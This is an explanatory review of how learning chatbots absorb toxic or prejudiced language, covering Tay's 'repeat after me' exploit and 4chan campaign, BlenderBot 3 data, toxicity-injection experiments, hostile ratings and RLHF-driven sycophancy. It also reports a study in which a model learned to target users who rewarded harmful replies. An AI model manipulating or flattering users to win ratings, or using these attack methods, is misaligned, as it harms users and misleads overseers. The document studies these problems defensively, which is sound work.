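# Designs for learning chatbots facing prejudiced or toxic user language

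## Learning chatbots, hostile users and the case of Tay

A chatbot is a program that holds a conversation in ordinary language. Some chatbots stay as their developers built them, but a learning chatbot's replies change depending on what earlier or current users wrote to it or how they rated it. Learning from users is useful because they bring up subjects and phrasings that paid testers never think of. But hostile users abuse the chatbot or try to teach it bad behaviour, and what they type can resurface in its replies to other people.

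Learning chatbots can encounter two overlapping kinds of harmful language. Toxic language is rude, insulting, threatening or hateful, and likely to drive people out of a conversation. Prejudiced language demeans people for belonging to a group, and it need not contain an offensive word. For example, a slur filter will miss a polite claim that people of one nationality can't handle money. A designer can try to keep the chatbot from learning or repeating toxic or prejudiced language, or can make the chatbot object to it.

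### How users change a chatbot's replies

Most present-day chatbots run on a language model, a program whose output depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. BlenderBot 3, a research chatbot that Meta opened to the public in 2022, has 175 billion of them. The model takes in a context, made up of the conversation so far and any instructions from the developer. It computes a probability for every possible next word or word fragment, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the reply is complete. The probability of a reply *r* can therefore be written *p(r | c, w)*, where *c* is the context and *w* the weights. Anyone who wants to change later replies has to change *c* or *w*, which users can do in three ways.

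In conversation retraining, developers save conversations and periodically train the model on them, which changes its weights and makes the training text more probable. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) point out in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* that when both sides of a conversation play similar roles, developers can train the model to imitate the users' messages. The chatbot then picks up users' good and bad habits. If developers train only on the chatbot's replies, users still influence the model because they steered the conversations in which those replies arose.

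User ratings change the weights too. People talking to BlenderBot 3 could give any reply a thumbs up or a thumbs down, and after a thumbs down they could choose a reason, such as "off topic" or "inappropriate". Only 31% of users ever rated a reply, and fewer than one reply in twenty was rated. To make more use of so few ratings, developers train a reward model, which predicts how people would judge a reply, and use its scores to make well-rated kinds of reply more probable. A fairly small number of raters can therefore affect the scores of replies that nobody rated. A hostile user can exploit this by approving an offensive reply or marking down a decent one.

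The third route is through the context, and it leaves the weights unchanged. Whatever a user types becomes part of the context for the next reply, so its effect is immediate and normally ends with the conversation. The effect lasts longer if the product has a memory, as BlenderBot 3 did, which stores text from earlier conversations so that the software can add it to the context later. Deleting bad text from a memory is easier than undoing a change in the weights, which requires the developer to retrain the model or go back to an older copy.

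### What happened to Tay

The best-known case of hostile users, Tay, predates the current generation of models. Microsoft released the chatbot, which imitated the online slang of Americans aged 18 to 24, on Twitter and the messaging services Kik and GroupMe on 23 March 2016. The company called it an experiment in "conversational understanding" and promised that Tay would get smarter the more people chatted with it. *Microsoft Unveils Sarcastic Millennial Chat Bot Powered By Artificial Intelligence* (Vanian, 2016), published on launch day, reported the little that Microsoft had disclosed about how Tay was built. The company had used anonymised public data and material from a staff that included improvisational comedians, but it did not specify the type of AI. Tay would also record its conversations with each user to tailor its language to that person.

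Russell Thomas, a doctoral student in computational social science, compiled a timeline on the blog Exploring Possibility Space (2016). Users of 4chan, an anonymous message board, started a thread about Tay at 11:00 on launch day. For almost six hours they goaded the bot more or less at random, and Thomas saw no sign that they understood how it worked. At about 16:50 a Twitter user discovered by accident a command that made Tay post whatever text followed "repeat after me" at the start of a message. Instructions appeared on 4chan five minutes later. IEEE Spectrum's *In 2016, Microsoft’s Racist Chatbot Revealed the Dangers of Online Conversation* (2019) dates the coordination earlier, to a 4chan post that linked to Tay's account and urged readers to flood it with racist, misogynistic and antisemitic language.

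By the end of the day, Tay had posted tweets denying the Holocaust, praising Hitler and abusing feminists. Microsoft deleted many of the worst and took Tay offline shortly after midnight, about 16 hours after the launch. MIT Technology Review's *Why Microsoft Accidentally Unleashed a Neo-Nazi Sexbot* (2016) reported that Tay had sent over 96,000 tweets to more than 50,000 followers. Over 16 hours, that is about a hundred tweets a minute, far too many for staff to read before they were posted. Tay came back online once, by accident, on 30 March, and repeatedly posted "You are too fast, please take a rest" until Microsoft removed it again.

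Microsoft's first statement, reported by DW, blamed "a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's commenting skills". Peter Lee, the company's head of research, then apologised in Microsoft's *Learning from Tay’s introduction* (2016). Rivas, Chelsi and colleagues (2020) reproduce part of his account in *Chatbot Deployment Considerations for Application-Agnostic Human-Machine Dialogues*. Lee wrote that the team had built in "a lot of filtering", run user studies with diverse groups and stress-tested the bot. It chose Twitter because it expected Tay to improve by interacting with a massive group of users. Lee conceded a "critical oversight for this specific attack" but, as Thomas complained, never named the "repeat after me" command as the cause.

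### Dictated replies and learned replies

Much of the evidence suggests that users dictated Tay's offensive tweets, although the usual account is that they taught the chatbot to be racist in less than a day. *Repeat After Me* (2016), a post on the security blog flyingpenguin, analysed tens of thousands of Tay's tweets and reported that almost all the objectionable ones were dictated. A user gave the command, Tay posted the text, and the user circulated a screenshot with the command cropped out. A bot that repeats a sentence on command has learned nothing from it, because a rule is simply copying the sentence from the context.

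The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft’s AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016) agreed that many of the nastiest tweets were copies, but also found offensive ones that nobody had dictated. Asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay replied that Gervais had "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". IEEE Spectrum cites this reply as proof that Tay had absorbed language from its attackers, but it is weak proof. Thomas thought it looked like an ordinary generated sentence that joined words often found together in a large body of text, and a bot could produce that from its original training data without 4chan. Tay was also inconsistent. Within 15 hours it called feminism a "cancer" and wrote "i love feminism now", which looks more like replies that varied with the conversation than a lasting shift in one direction.

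A better test would be to look for a phrase that one user dictated and Tay later repeated, unprompted, to someone else. Thomas first claimed on Exploring Possibility Space that this had happened, but withdrew the claim after searching for cases and finding none. The failed search is only limited evidence that it never happened, because Microsoft was deleting tweets at the time and Thomas had no access to Tay's code.

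Some later accounts are much more confident. Rivas and colleagues state that every new conversation went into a database on which the model then trained itself, and that Tay added dictated phrases to its vocabulary. They rely on press reports and other secondary sources, not on technical documentation. An anonymous commenter on Thomas's blog, claiming to have worked on Tay, called it a search engine with no AI. New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm* (2019) observes that Microsoft identified the training material only as "public data". Judging by the public evidence, most of the worst tweets were probably dictated, but nobody outside Microsoft can tell whether hostile users changed the underlying model. Tay is good evidence that hostile users will turn up quickly and find whatever weaknesses a chatbot has, but it is poor evidence about retraining on conversations, even though it is the standard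 example.

Thomas quotes the developer of a more modest chatbot that turned "casually racist" a day or two after it went live. The developer read the logs and traced the bot's hostility towards Asian people to one vitriolic user. Some months and many conversations later, the racism had become rarer but had not gone away. This is a single anecdote from an internet forum, but it is a clearer case than Tay because the developer could check the logs.

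### Xiaoice

Microsoft had reason to expect better, because it had already run a similar chatbot in China. Xiaoice launched in 2014, and by Tay's release it had talked with 15 million people on the social network Weibo, according to Vanian. Rivas and colleagues report 40 million conversations without a major problem. People also used Xiaoice differently from Tay. Santa Clara University's *A Tale of Two Chatbots* quotes a New York Times report that many turned to Xiaoice after a broken heart or the loss of a job.

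Tay and Xiaoice differed in too many ways for the comparison to show that Chinese users were nicer or that Xiaoice was better engineered. New America notes that Xiaoice operated where free speech is more restricted, so some of the protection may have come from outside the chatbot. Xiaoice also went offline for a time in 2017 after a political embarrassment, and from then on it avoided politically sensitive terms. The contrast suggests that a chatbot's record depends heavily on where it runs and who talks to it, so a clean record in one setting is weak evidence that it will behave well in another.

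### How common hostile users are

Tay faced an organised campaign, whereas BlenderBot 3 shows how people behave in more ordinary use. Meta put it on a public website for adults in the United States, and Xu and colleagues analysed 227,637 conversations from 5 August to 17 November 2022. They classed a conversation as adversarial if the bot's safety classifier, a separate model that labels messages as acceptable or not, had flagged more than 5% of its messages. By that rule, 60,128 conversations, or 26%, were adversarial. The paper also gives a rounder figure of about 30%, which refers to participants rather than conversations.

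A conversation of fewer than 20 messages counts as adversarial with only one flagged message, and one of about 25 messages, the average for adversarial conversations, needs only two. The group therefore includes both people who sent slurs repeatedly and people who swore twice to see what would happen. The researchers themselves call the split "relatively arbitrary".

Crowdworkers provided a firmer estimate. They labelled about 7,000 of the users' messages, with three workers to a message, and found 10.3% inappropriate. The share was 23.0% in adversarial conversations and 4.8% in the rest. Multiplied by the number of messages in each group, these rates imply that the adversarial quarter of conversations produced about two-thirds of all inappropriate user messages, and that the other third came from conversations that looked normal. Discarding every adversarial conversation would therefore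 leave that third in place. It would also remove many acceptable messages, because the crowdworkers rated 45.5% of user messages in the adversarial group as good.

The chatbot behaved better than the people talking to it. Crowdworkers judged 0.6% of its replies inappropriate in standard conversations and 2.4% in adversarial ones. Part of that gap may come from how the conversations were sorted, since they were classed as adversarial because they contained flagged messages.

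These figures come from one free research demonstration in one country, and provoking the bot was much of its appeal. Someone who wants an assistant to fix a spreadsheet has less reason to provoke it, so the rates may not apply to assistants used for work. Meta later trained a successor, BlenderBot 3x, on these conversations, which required separating good messages from bad.

### Avoidance and countering

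A user might tell a chatbot that landlords should never rent to immigrants because immigrants wreck the place. This message is plainly prejudiced, even though it contains no swear words.

A chatbot with an avoidance design is built not to learn, repeat or discuss prejudiced language. Its developers may strip such messages from the training data, block replies that contain certain words, or use a safety classifier. When the classifier in BlenderBot 3 flagged a draft reply as unsafe, the software replaced it with a canned (prewritten) reply. One example from Xu and colleagues would fit the landlord message: "This seems to be a sensitive subject. Can we talk about something else?" The user learns that the chatbot won't discuss the matter, but not what was wrong with the remark.

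In a countering design, the chatbot objects when a user uses prejudiced language. It might reply, "That's unfair to immigrants. Some tenants look after a home and some don't, wherever they were born." Researchers call this counterspeech, a reply that challenges hateful or prejudiced speech instead of removing it. The chatbot has to recognise the prejudice, which is harder than spotting a slur, and take a side.

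Tay had a few prepared answers of both kinds. It gave safe ones about the death of Eric Garner, a Black man whom New York police had put in a chokehold in 2014. On Gamergate, an online harassment campaign against women in the video game industry, it told several users in nearly identical words: "Gamer Gate sux. All genders are equal and should be treated fairly." This repetition suggests that a person wrote the objection in advance. Both kinds of answer protect only the topics that somebody anticipated, and neither could help once users found a command that let them write Tay's replies themselves.

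Avoidance can control what a chatbot learns as well as what it posts, whereas countering controls only the reply. A chatbot that objects to prejudice may come to object less if it is later retrained on the messages and ratings of the people it objected to. A countering design therefore also needs some control over what the chatbot learns.

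## Retraining on conversations and the language a chatbot picks up

When a developer retrains a chatbot on its conversations, how much of the users' language it picks up depends largely on whose messages it is trained to imitate and whether anyone sorts them first.

### One cycle of retraining

A retraining cycle begins when the developer saves recent conversations. Software then cuts them into pairs, each with a context (the last few messages) and the response that came next. Weeks, Cheruvu and colleagues (2023) ran such cycles in the laboratory in *A First Look at Toxicity Injection Attacks on Open-domain Chatbots*. They used the previous three messages as the context and only users' messages as responses. Suppose a chatbot asks, "How's the new flat?" and the user answers, "Better, now that the immigrants next door have gone." The question becomes the context and the answer becomes the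 response.

The developer then adjusts the weights *w* to make the responses more probable. For a response *r* made up of the words *r₁* to *rₙ*, following a context *c*, training maximises the log-likelihood:

log *p(r | c, w)* = log *p(r₁ | c, w)* + log *p(r₂ | c, r₁, w)* + … + log *p(rₙ | c, r₁ … rₙ₋₁, w)*

Each term on the right is the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word the user wrote next. A word with a probability of 1% adds −4.6 to the sum and one with a probability of 10% adds −2.3, so the sum rises as the user's wording becomes more probable. No term depends on whether the response is kind, true or prejudiced.

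Finally, the developer puts the retrained model online, and its new conversations become training data for the next cycle. Through retraining, a message can't affect anyone else's conversation until the next update.

Using users' messages as the responses trains the chatbot to write what users wrote. In the example, a person answered a chatbot's question about a flat with a line about immigrants, and training treats that line as the right thing for the chatbot to write. If someone later asks the chatbot the same question, it is slightly more likely to give that answer. One pair among thousands will rarely make a visible difference, but a hundred users making similar remarks might.

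### The self-feeding chatbot

Designers wanted to retrain chatbots on user conversations because paying people to write practice conversations is expensive, and what they write often differs from what users go on to talk about. A deployed chatbot collects relevant conversations at almost no cost. In *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment*, Hancock, Bordes and colleagues (2019) proposed a "self-feeding chatbot" that would gather its own training examples from these conversations.

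Their chatbot estimated how satisfied each user was from their messages. If the estimate was above a threshold, it saved the user's next message as an example to imitate. If it was below, the chatbot apologised and asked, "What should I have said instead?" The researchers also trained the model to predict users' answers, which nobody had inspected or cleaned.

The test measured how often the model picked the real human reply out of 20 candidates. A model trained on 20,000 examples from conversations between people was right 30.3% of the time. Adding 60,000 messages from satisfied users raised that to 35.4%, and adding 60,000 corrections as well raised it to 39.7%. The method helped less when the developer already had more human data. Starting from 131,000 human examples, the same additions raised accuracy only from 44.7% to 46.3%.

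As an alternative, Hancock and colleagues tried training the chatbot on its own replies. Accuracy fell from 30.3% to 19.3%, or to 22.7% when they kept only the replies that seemed to have satisfied the user. They preferred users' messages because training a model on its own replies reinforces its mistakes.

These results are weak evidence about how the design would handle hostile users. The people in the experiment were crowdworkers instructed to chat naturally, and the software checked whether they were satisfied but not whether their messages were abusive. Someone who enjoys baiting a chatbot may appear satisfied and, if asked what the chatbot should have said, may answer with abuse. The chatbot also chose every reply from a set of 127,712 that people had written earlier, so it could not repeat a new insult.

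### BlenderBot 3x and the public's messages

Meta tried the idea on the public in 2023, when it trained BlenderBot 3x, the successor to BlenderBot 3. The models are now old, but the experiment is unusually informative because Xu and colleagues compared several ways of using the same conversations. They worked with a small version of BlenderBot 3 with 3 billion weights. They measured the share of replies that a reward model classed as good, and the overlap in wording, called F1, between the replies and reference answers written by members of the research lab.

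| Conversation data added to training | Replies classed as good | Overlap with lab-written answers (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 83.3% | 16.52 |
| All users' messages | 79.0% | 15.27 |
| All the chatbot's replies | 84.2% | 16.63 |
| Replies that users had rated, without a reward model | 85.1% | 15.22 |
| Only replies that the reward model labelled good | 90.3% | 16.64 |
| Replies that the reward model labelled good or bad | 90.4% | 17.48 |
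| The same, with a second round | 94.5% | 17.76 |

Imitating users made the chatbot worse, whereas Hancock and colleagues had found that imitating crowdworkers made it better. Xu and colleagues suggest two reasons. The first is that many of the users' messages were poor or toxic. Crowdworkers rated only 66.3% of them good, compared with 83.1% of the chatbot's replies. The second is that the test was on the chatbot's side of the conversation, and people talking to a bot quiz it, tease it and give it orders, which isn't how the bot should behave. The experiment can't separate these explanations, so the drop of about four points does not measure how much toxicity the model picked up.

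Imitating users can still work when most of them behave well. Xu and colleagues mention LIGHT, an earlier dialogue system in which people played characters and received a score for how well they played them. Most of its users behaved well, and training on their side of the conversations brought large improvements.

Sorting the chatbot's replies helped far more than adding all of them. The reward model's scores should be read with some caution, though, because it both chose the training examples and graded the results, so a chatbot could score higher by learning patterns that the reward model scores too highly. Human ratings are a better check. When Meta applied the method to the full-size model, crowdworkers rated 94.4% of replies good after three rounds, up from 85.3%, and the share they called inappropriate fell from 1.3% to 0.4%.

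However, the crowdworkers saw only replies to conversations that Meta had judged safe. In the most adversarial conversations, the small baseline model gave safe replies 64.2% of the time, compared with 59.8% for the model trained on replies labelled good or bad. Training a chatbot to give generally better replies evidently doesn't guarantee better replies to abuse. Xu and colleagues think that the reward model measured many things besides safety, and that some of the replies it labelled good were unsafe.

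### Training against bad examples

Ordinary training can only make text more probable, so a developer who finds a prejudiced reply in the logs can do little except delete it. Meta instead trained on bad replies using the Cringe loss, which Adolphs, Gao and colleagues introduced in *The CRINGE Loss* (2022). A loss is a number that training tries to make small. For good examples, the method keeps the usual loss, the negative log-likelihood. For bad examples, it adds a loss that compares each word of the bad reply with something else the model might have written at that point.

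Before a language model turns its preferences into probabilities, it gives every possible next word a score. Call the score of the word in the bad reply *s⁻*. The software looks at the model's highest-scoring alternatives, picks one at random in proportion to its probability, and calls its score *s⁺*. The loss for that word is

log(1 + exp(*s⁻* − *s⁺*))

If the bad word scores 5 and the alternative scores 3, the loss is about 2.1. If training lowers the bad word's score to 1, the loss falls to about 0.13, and lowering it further gains little. The method moves the bad word's score below those of the alternatives, and nobody has to write a better reply. The developer adds this loss to the ordinary one, multiplied by a number that sets how much the bad examples count.

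Adolphs and colleagues also repeated the process. After training the model, they had it write new replies, used a classifier to label those replies good or bad, and trained again on the enlarged set. Repetition helps because the new labels apply to mistakes the current model makes, whereas the original examples may show mistakes it no longer makes.

Meta's results suggest that the bad examples helped modestly. The reward-model score was 90.3% after training only on replies labelled good and 90.4% after adding the bad ones. Overlap with lab-written answers rose from 16.64 to 17.48. In a separate test, Meta added unsafe replies to the training as bad examples. The model often became incoherent, its reward-model score fell from 90.4% to 71.3%, and it was barely safer than the baseline in the most adversarial conversations. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the Cringe loss, which they say shows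 a model what to avoid but not what to say instead. Pairing unsafe contexts with canned replies worked much better.

*Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) describes a more recent method, which targets the model's internal activity instead of its choice of words. A small classifier, called a probe, estimates whether that activity corresponds to toxic text, and training penalises the model whenever the estimate is high. The method is meant to let a model learn the information in an unfiltered collection of social media posts without becoming more toxic, which is close to what a learning chatbot needs.

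### How toxicity rises with the share of toxic conversations

Weeks and colleagues measured how toxic a chatbot becomes if a given share of its users are hostile, which neither Hancock and colleagues nor Xu and colleagues did. They simulated the users because exposing real people to the experiment would have been costly and ethically doubtful. Other chatbots played the ordinary users, and automated agents played the hostile ones. For each chatbot they tested, they generated 24,000 conversations of ten messages, made a chosen percentage of them toxic, retrained the chatbot on a sample of the users' messages and counted its toxic replies.

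They tested two small chatbots. One was BART, a general language model, which they had trained on everyday English dialogues. The other was an early BlenderBot, which Facebook had trained on conversations chosen to show empathy, personality, knowledge and an engaging manner. The ranges below cover three sources of hostile messages.

| Toxic conversations in the training data | BART, replies to polite messages | BlenderBot, replies to polite messages | BART, replies to toxic messages | BlenderBot, replies to toxic messages |
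|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0.04% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.1–0.2% | 9.6–13.8% | 4.6–4.7% |
| 10% | 0.6–3.4% | 0.3–2.7% | 17.6–37.8% | 24.4–31.8% |
| 30% | 1.5–22.0% | 0.6–7.6% | 31.3–60.5% | 36.9–43.2% |

Retraining by itself did almost no harm (top row), so the hostile conversations caused the increases in toxic replies. The size of the increases also depended heavily on what the next user wrote. When 1% of the retraining conversations were toxic, both chatbots stayed almost entirely polite to polite users, but roughly one in twenty to one in seven of their replies to toxic messages were toxic.

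A plausible reason is that the chatbots learned to answer insults with insults. Each hostile agent stayed abusive throughout a conversation, so its later messages often followed other toxic messages. Adolphs and colleagues describe the same pattern between people on the internet, where one toxic remark commonly provokes another. This is a problem for a countering design, because the chatbot is supposed to object to abuse in the same situations where retraining has made it most likely to respond with abuse.

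Weeks and colleagues concluded that BlenderBot was more resilient than the BART chatbot and suspected that this was because it had been trained for traits such as empathy. At the highest share of toxic conversations, at most 7.6% of BlenderBot's replies to polite messages were toxic, compared with 22.0% for BART. But BlenderBot was the larger model, with 400 million weights to BART's 140 million, and the two differed in other ways, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of that training. The advantage also mostly disappeared when users were toxic. With 10% of conversations toxic, the two chatbots' ranges overlapped, and BlenderBot's lowest figure was higher than BART's.

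The best real-world comparison for these shares is BlenderBot 3's public trial, where about a tenth of users' messages were inappropriate. That looks close to the 10% row, although "inappropriate" includes milder messages than the ones the hostile agents sent. The toxicity rates are probably somewhat too low, because the classifier that counted toxic replies caught only about two-thirds of toxic messages in testing. On the other hand, the researchers did not filter the training data in this part of the study, and a careful developer would.

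### Experiments on newer models

Later experiments complicate the rule that toxic training data makes toxic models. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a series of models with a billion weights each from scratch. They kept the amount of clean web text constant and added varying amounts of text from 4chan, the message board whose users had attacked Tay, up to 25% of the total. They then scored the toxicity of the models' output on a scale from 0 to 100.

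The models with more 4chan text wrote more toxic sentences at first. On one set of test prompts, toxicity rose from 41.4 with no 4chan text to 49.5 with 10%. The order reversed after detoxification, which is later training to make a model less toxic. A common method, training on pairs of better and worse answers, lowered the score to only 38.9 for the model with no 4chan text, but to 27.5 for the model with 10%. The best results came at 10% to 15%, and toxicity rose again above that. Li and colleagues argue that a model needs enough examples of toxic language to represent it separately from other things, and that later training can then suppress it more precisely.

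Despite this, hostile users can still harm a learning chatbot. Li and colleagues trained their model on toxic text first and detoxified it afterwards. In conversation retraining, users' messages usually arrive after the developer has trained the model to behave. The developer would have to repeat the safety training after every retraining cycle to get a comparable benefit, and Li and colleagues didn't test whether that works.

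Additional training can weaken a model's safety even without toxic data. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that after a Mistral model was trained on Dolly, an ordinary collection of instructions and answers, its harmful responses became more toxic on average, and the worst ones much more so. If a chatbot gets worse after retraining, its developer therefore can't assume that hostile users are to blame without running the same amount of training on clean data for comparison, as Weeks and colleagues did.

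Low-quality text may also have lasting effects. *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"* (2025) reports that existing models did worse on cognitive tests after further training on junk posts from Twitter/X. Some of the junk also brought out what the paper calls "dark" personality traits, and the damage persisted after several attempts to repair it. Junk is not the same as toxic language, but the finding gives reason to doubt that a developer can undo a bad retraining cycle simply by training the model further. The share of bad data is also an unreliable guide to its effect. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that adding clean data can sometimes strengthen the effect of the bad data.

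None of these experiments retrained a chatbot on conversations with its own users. They show that the order of training and the mix of data matter, but they can't establish what percentage of hostile messages would be safe to train a current assistant on.

### SimSimi and Lee Luda

SimSimi, a South Korean chatbot dating from 2002, lets users teach it replies directly. In conversation retraining, by contrast, users influence a model indirectly through thousands of training pairs. Thailand banned the app in 2012 after users taught it profanity and criticism of leading politicians. In April 2018 it went offline in Brazil, where it was popular with children, after accusations that it sent sexual language, bullying messages and death threats. Its developer admitted that the app had "a significant negative social impact" there.

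The chatbot Lee Luda, or Iruda, learned its language from people who did not know their messages would be used to train it. The company Scatter Lab gave it the persona of a 20-year-old student, and it attracted more than 750,000 users on Facebook Messenger in under a month. In January 2021 users complained of racist, homophobic and ableist remarks. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea*, an account of the regulator's case, Scatter Lab had trained the chatbot on about 9.4 billion messages that 600,000 people had written on KakaoTalk, a popular messaging app. The company had collected the messages through two of its other apps, Text At and Science of Love.

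The company also put 100 million messages from women in their twenties into a database, and Lee Luda answered users by selecting one of these messages. An offensive reply from that database was therefore something a real person had written, probably to a friend or partner. Unlike the users who attacked Tay, these people weren't trying to corrupt a chatbot. Remarks between two people who know each other can be offensive when a chatbot sends them to a stranger, and a developer who guards only against hostile users would miss them.

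South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission fined Scatter Lab 103.3 million won (about $92,900) in April 2021 for eight violations of privacy law. The terms of the two apps mentioned "New Service Development", but the commission ruled that this didn't count as explicit consent, because users could not have foreseen that their messages would be used for a chatbot. It also found that the company had made no effort to delete or encrypt names, phone numbers and addresses. The violations concerned only personal data, so a company could comply with the ruling and still build a chatbot that made the same prejudiced remarks.

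People whose messages Scatter Lab had used then sued. A Seoul court ruled for them on 12 June 2025, according to *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab*, a case summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells. The court rejected the company's arguments that it had sufficiently disguised people's identities and that the training counted as scientific research. Lee (2025) reported in *South Korean AI developer appeals court-ordered payouts in data-breach lawsuit* that the court awarded between 100,000 and 400,000 won ($73 to about $290) per person and that Scatter Lab appealed. The training data included messages from 600,000 people, so even small awards could become expensive if many more of them sued.

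Much larger products have also been trained on users' conversations. Weeks and colleagues noted in 2023 that, by OpenAI's account, ChatGPT was updated on conversations with users, and that the companion app Replika trained on them to make its replies more personal. Those descriptions are three years old and don't cover how long a message waits before it enters training or what filtering it goes through first. These details matter more than the fact that a company trains on chats, because a delay gives staff time to find an organised campaign and a filter determines how much of it reaches the model.

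## How users' ratings change a chatbot's readiness to object

Users' ratings can change a chatbot even if its developer never trains it on their messages. This is a particular problem for chatbots designed to counter prejudice, because the person most likely to rate an objection is the one who made the prejudiced remark.

### From a thumbs up to a different reply

The developer first trains the reward model on replies and users' reactions to them. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta did this for its assistant, Meta AI. Users could put a heart on a reply, which Meta calls a Love reaction, but only about one reply in a thousand got one. The researchers therefore built a set of a million replies in which 10% had hearts, and trained a model on it to estimate the probability that a reply would get one.

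Next, the chatbot writes several replies to the same message, the reward model scores them, and training favours the high-scoring ones. Pursuing the score alone would go wrong. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical account of deep learning, the chatbot could collapse onto a narrow set of replies that score well only because of errors in the reward model. Developers therefore put a price on drifting away from the original chatbot, and training maximises

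average reward − β × (divergence from the original chatbot)

The divergence here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the trained chatbot's probabilities differ from the original's. The number β (beta) sets how heavily training penalizes that difference. As β increases, the chatbot stays closer to the original and the reward has less influence.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) derives the best possible solution. For a reply *r* in a context *c*, with reward *R(c, r)*, it is

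trained probability of *r* = original probability of *r* × exp(*R(c, r)* / β) / *Z(c)*

*Z(c)* is a constant that makes the probabilities of all possible replies add up to 1. The trained probability is therefore proportional to the original probability times exp(*R*/β). The objective equals a constant minus β times the divergence between the trained probabilities and the right-hand side of this equation. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two match, so the objective is highest when they match.

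Real training only approximates this result, because no model can set the probability of every reply independently. The formula is still a good guide to what ratings can and can't do. Training multiplies the chatbot's existing probabilities, so a reply that had zero probability before training still has zero probability afterward. Ratings mostly change how often the chatbot gives one familiar kind of reply rather than another.

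### An example with invented numbers

In an example with invented numbers, a user says that landlords should never rent to immigrants. Before training, the chatbot objects 80% of the time and gives an agreeable reply the other 20%. Users like 30% of the objections and 60% of the agreeable replies.

The reward here is the log-odds of a like, log(*p* / (1 − *p*)), where *p* is the probability of a like. An objection has a reward of log(0.3/0.7) = −0.847 and an agreeable reply has a reward of log(0.6/0.4) = 0.405, a gap of about 1.25. The odds of an objection start at 4 to 1, and training multiplies them by exp(−1.25/β). With β = 1, the multiplier is about 0.29, so the odds fall to 1.14 to 1 and the chatbot objects about 53% of the time. With β = 0.5, the multiplier is about 0.08 and the chatbot objects about 25% of the time.

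The result also depends on how firmly the chatbot objected to begin with:

| Objections before training | After training, β = 2 | After training, β = 1 | After training, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 68% | 53% | 25% |
| 99% | 98% | 97% | 89% |

Training on users' ratings has little effect on a chatbot that almost always objects, because such a chatbot gives few agreeable replies for the training to reinforce. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove more generally that ratings have almost no effect when a model is already confident of its answer whatever the user thinks. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is training on human ratings or preferences. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or its own standards.)

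That protection can weaken over several rounds. If the developer treats the retrained chatbot as the new original and users' ratings stay the same, a second round at β = 1 takes the first chatbot from 53% to about 25%, the same as a single round at β = 0.5. Measuring drift from the first version in every round would prevent this.

### Who rates the objection

A reward model scores a reply in its context, so its scores for replies to prejudiced remarks depend mainly on users' ratings of such replies. Suppose 95% of a chatbot's users dislike prejudice. Most of their ratings will be on replies about topics like recipes or homework. The ratings on replies to prejudiced remarks will come mostly from the other 5%, who wrote the remarks, and the majority's ratings on other topics will do little to offset them.

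Different raters could reverse the outcome. If they rated the same replies and liked 60% of the objections and 30% of the agreeable replies, training the same chatbot with the same method at β = 1 would raise objections from 80% to about 93%.

Shapira and colleagues suspect that this selection effect is general, and that training produces more sycophancy when the prompt's writer also rates the reply, because the writer is likely to share any mistake in the prompt. They did not test this, but a study from Meta lends it some support. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three collections of human choices between replies. For each collection, they subtracted the share of comparisons in which people preferred the less agreeable reply from the share in which people preferred the more agreeable one.

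When the user had made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, raters in Chatbot Arena, a public website where people vote on replies from competing models, favored the more agreeable reply by 23.4 percentage points. The margin was 3.4 points among crowdworkers whom Anthropic had asked to judge replies as if the requests were their own. In Community Alignment, which sampled annotators from five countries to study differences in values, raters favored the less agreeable reply by 2.3 points. The three datasets also differ in their instructions and in the claims people made, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of rating replies to one's own messages. It does show that a strong preference for agreement can disappear depending on who the raters are and how researchers question them.

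Training on user feedback can teach a chatbot to treat different raters differently. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) describes a model trained on feedback from simulated users in therapy-style conversations. Even when only 2% of the users would reward harmful replies, the model learned to identify them from clues in the conversation and behaved normally with everyone else. A chatbot might likewise keep objecting to prejudiced remarks from most users but give way to those who reward agreement, in which case its average rate of objection across all users would barely change.

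### How sincere the ratings are

The BlenderBot 3 trial allows a rare check of users' ratings against other people's judgement. Users liked 2.26% of the chatbot's replies and disliked about 2.2%. They liked 1.48% of replies in adversarial conversations and 2.58% in standard ones. Adversarial conversations contained 29% of the replies, so these rates imply that they produced only about 19% of the likes.

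Xu and colleagues asked crowdworkers to judge replies that users had already rated, to check whether the users' ratings were sincere. The table shows the share of these replies that the crowdworkers judged good.

| The user's reaction | Standard conversations | Adversarial conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Liked the reply | 91.7% | 80.9% |
| Left no rating | 84.8% | 76.6% |
| Marked it inappropriate | 44.0% | 50.0% |
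| Marked it off topic | 38.8% | 35.6% |

The replies that hostile users liked were a little better than the ones they left alone. They would have been worse if these users had mostly been rewarding bad replies as a joke, so Xu and colleagues took the result as a sign that much of the feedback in adversarial conversations was genuine.

Sincere ratings can still teach a chatbot to stop objecting. Someone who resents hearing that a remark was unfair to immigrants will give an honest thumbs down. The trial provides little evidence of how often this happens, because BlenderBot 3 was designed to steer away from such remarks rather than object to them. In the table, however, crowdworkers saw nothing wrong with almost half of the replies that users had marked inappropriate, which is a reason for caution about complaints.

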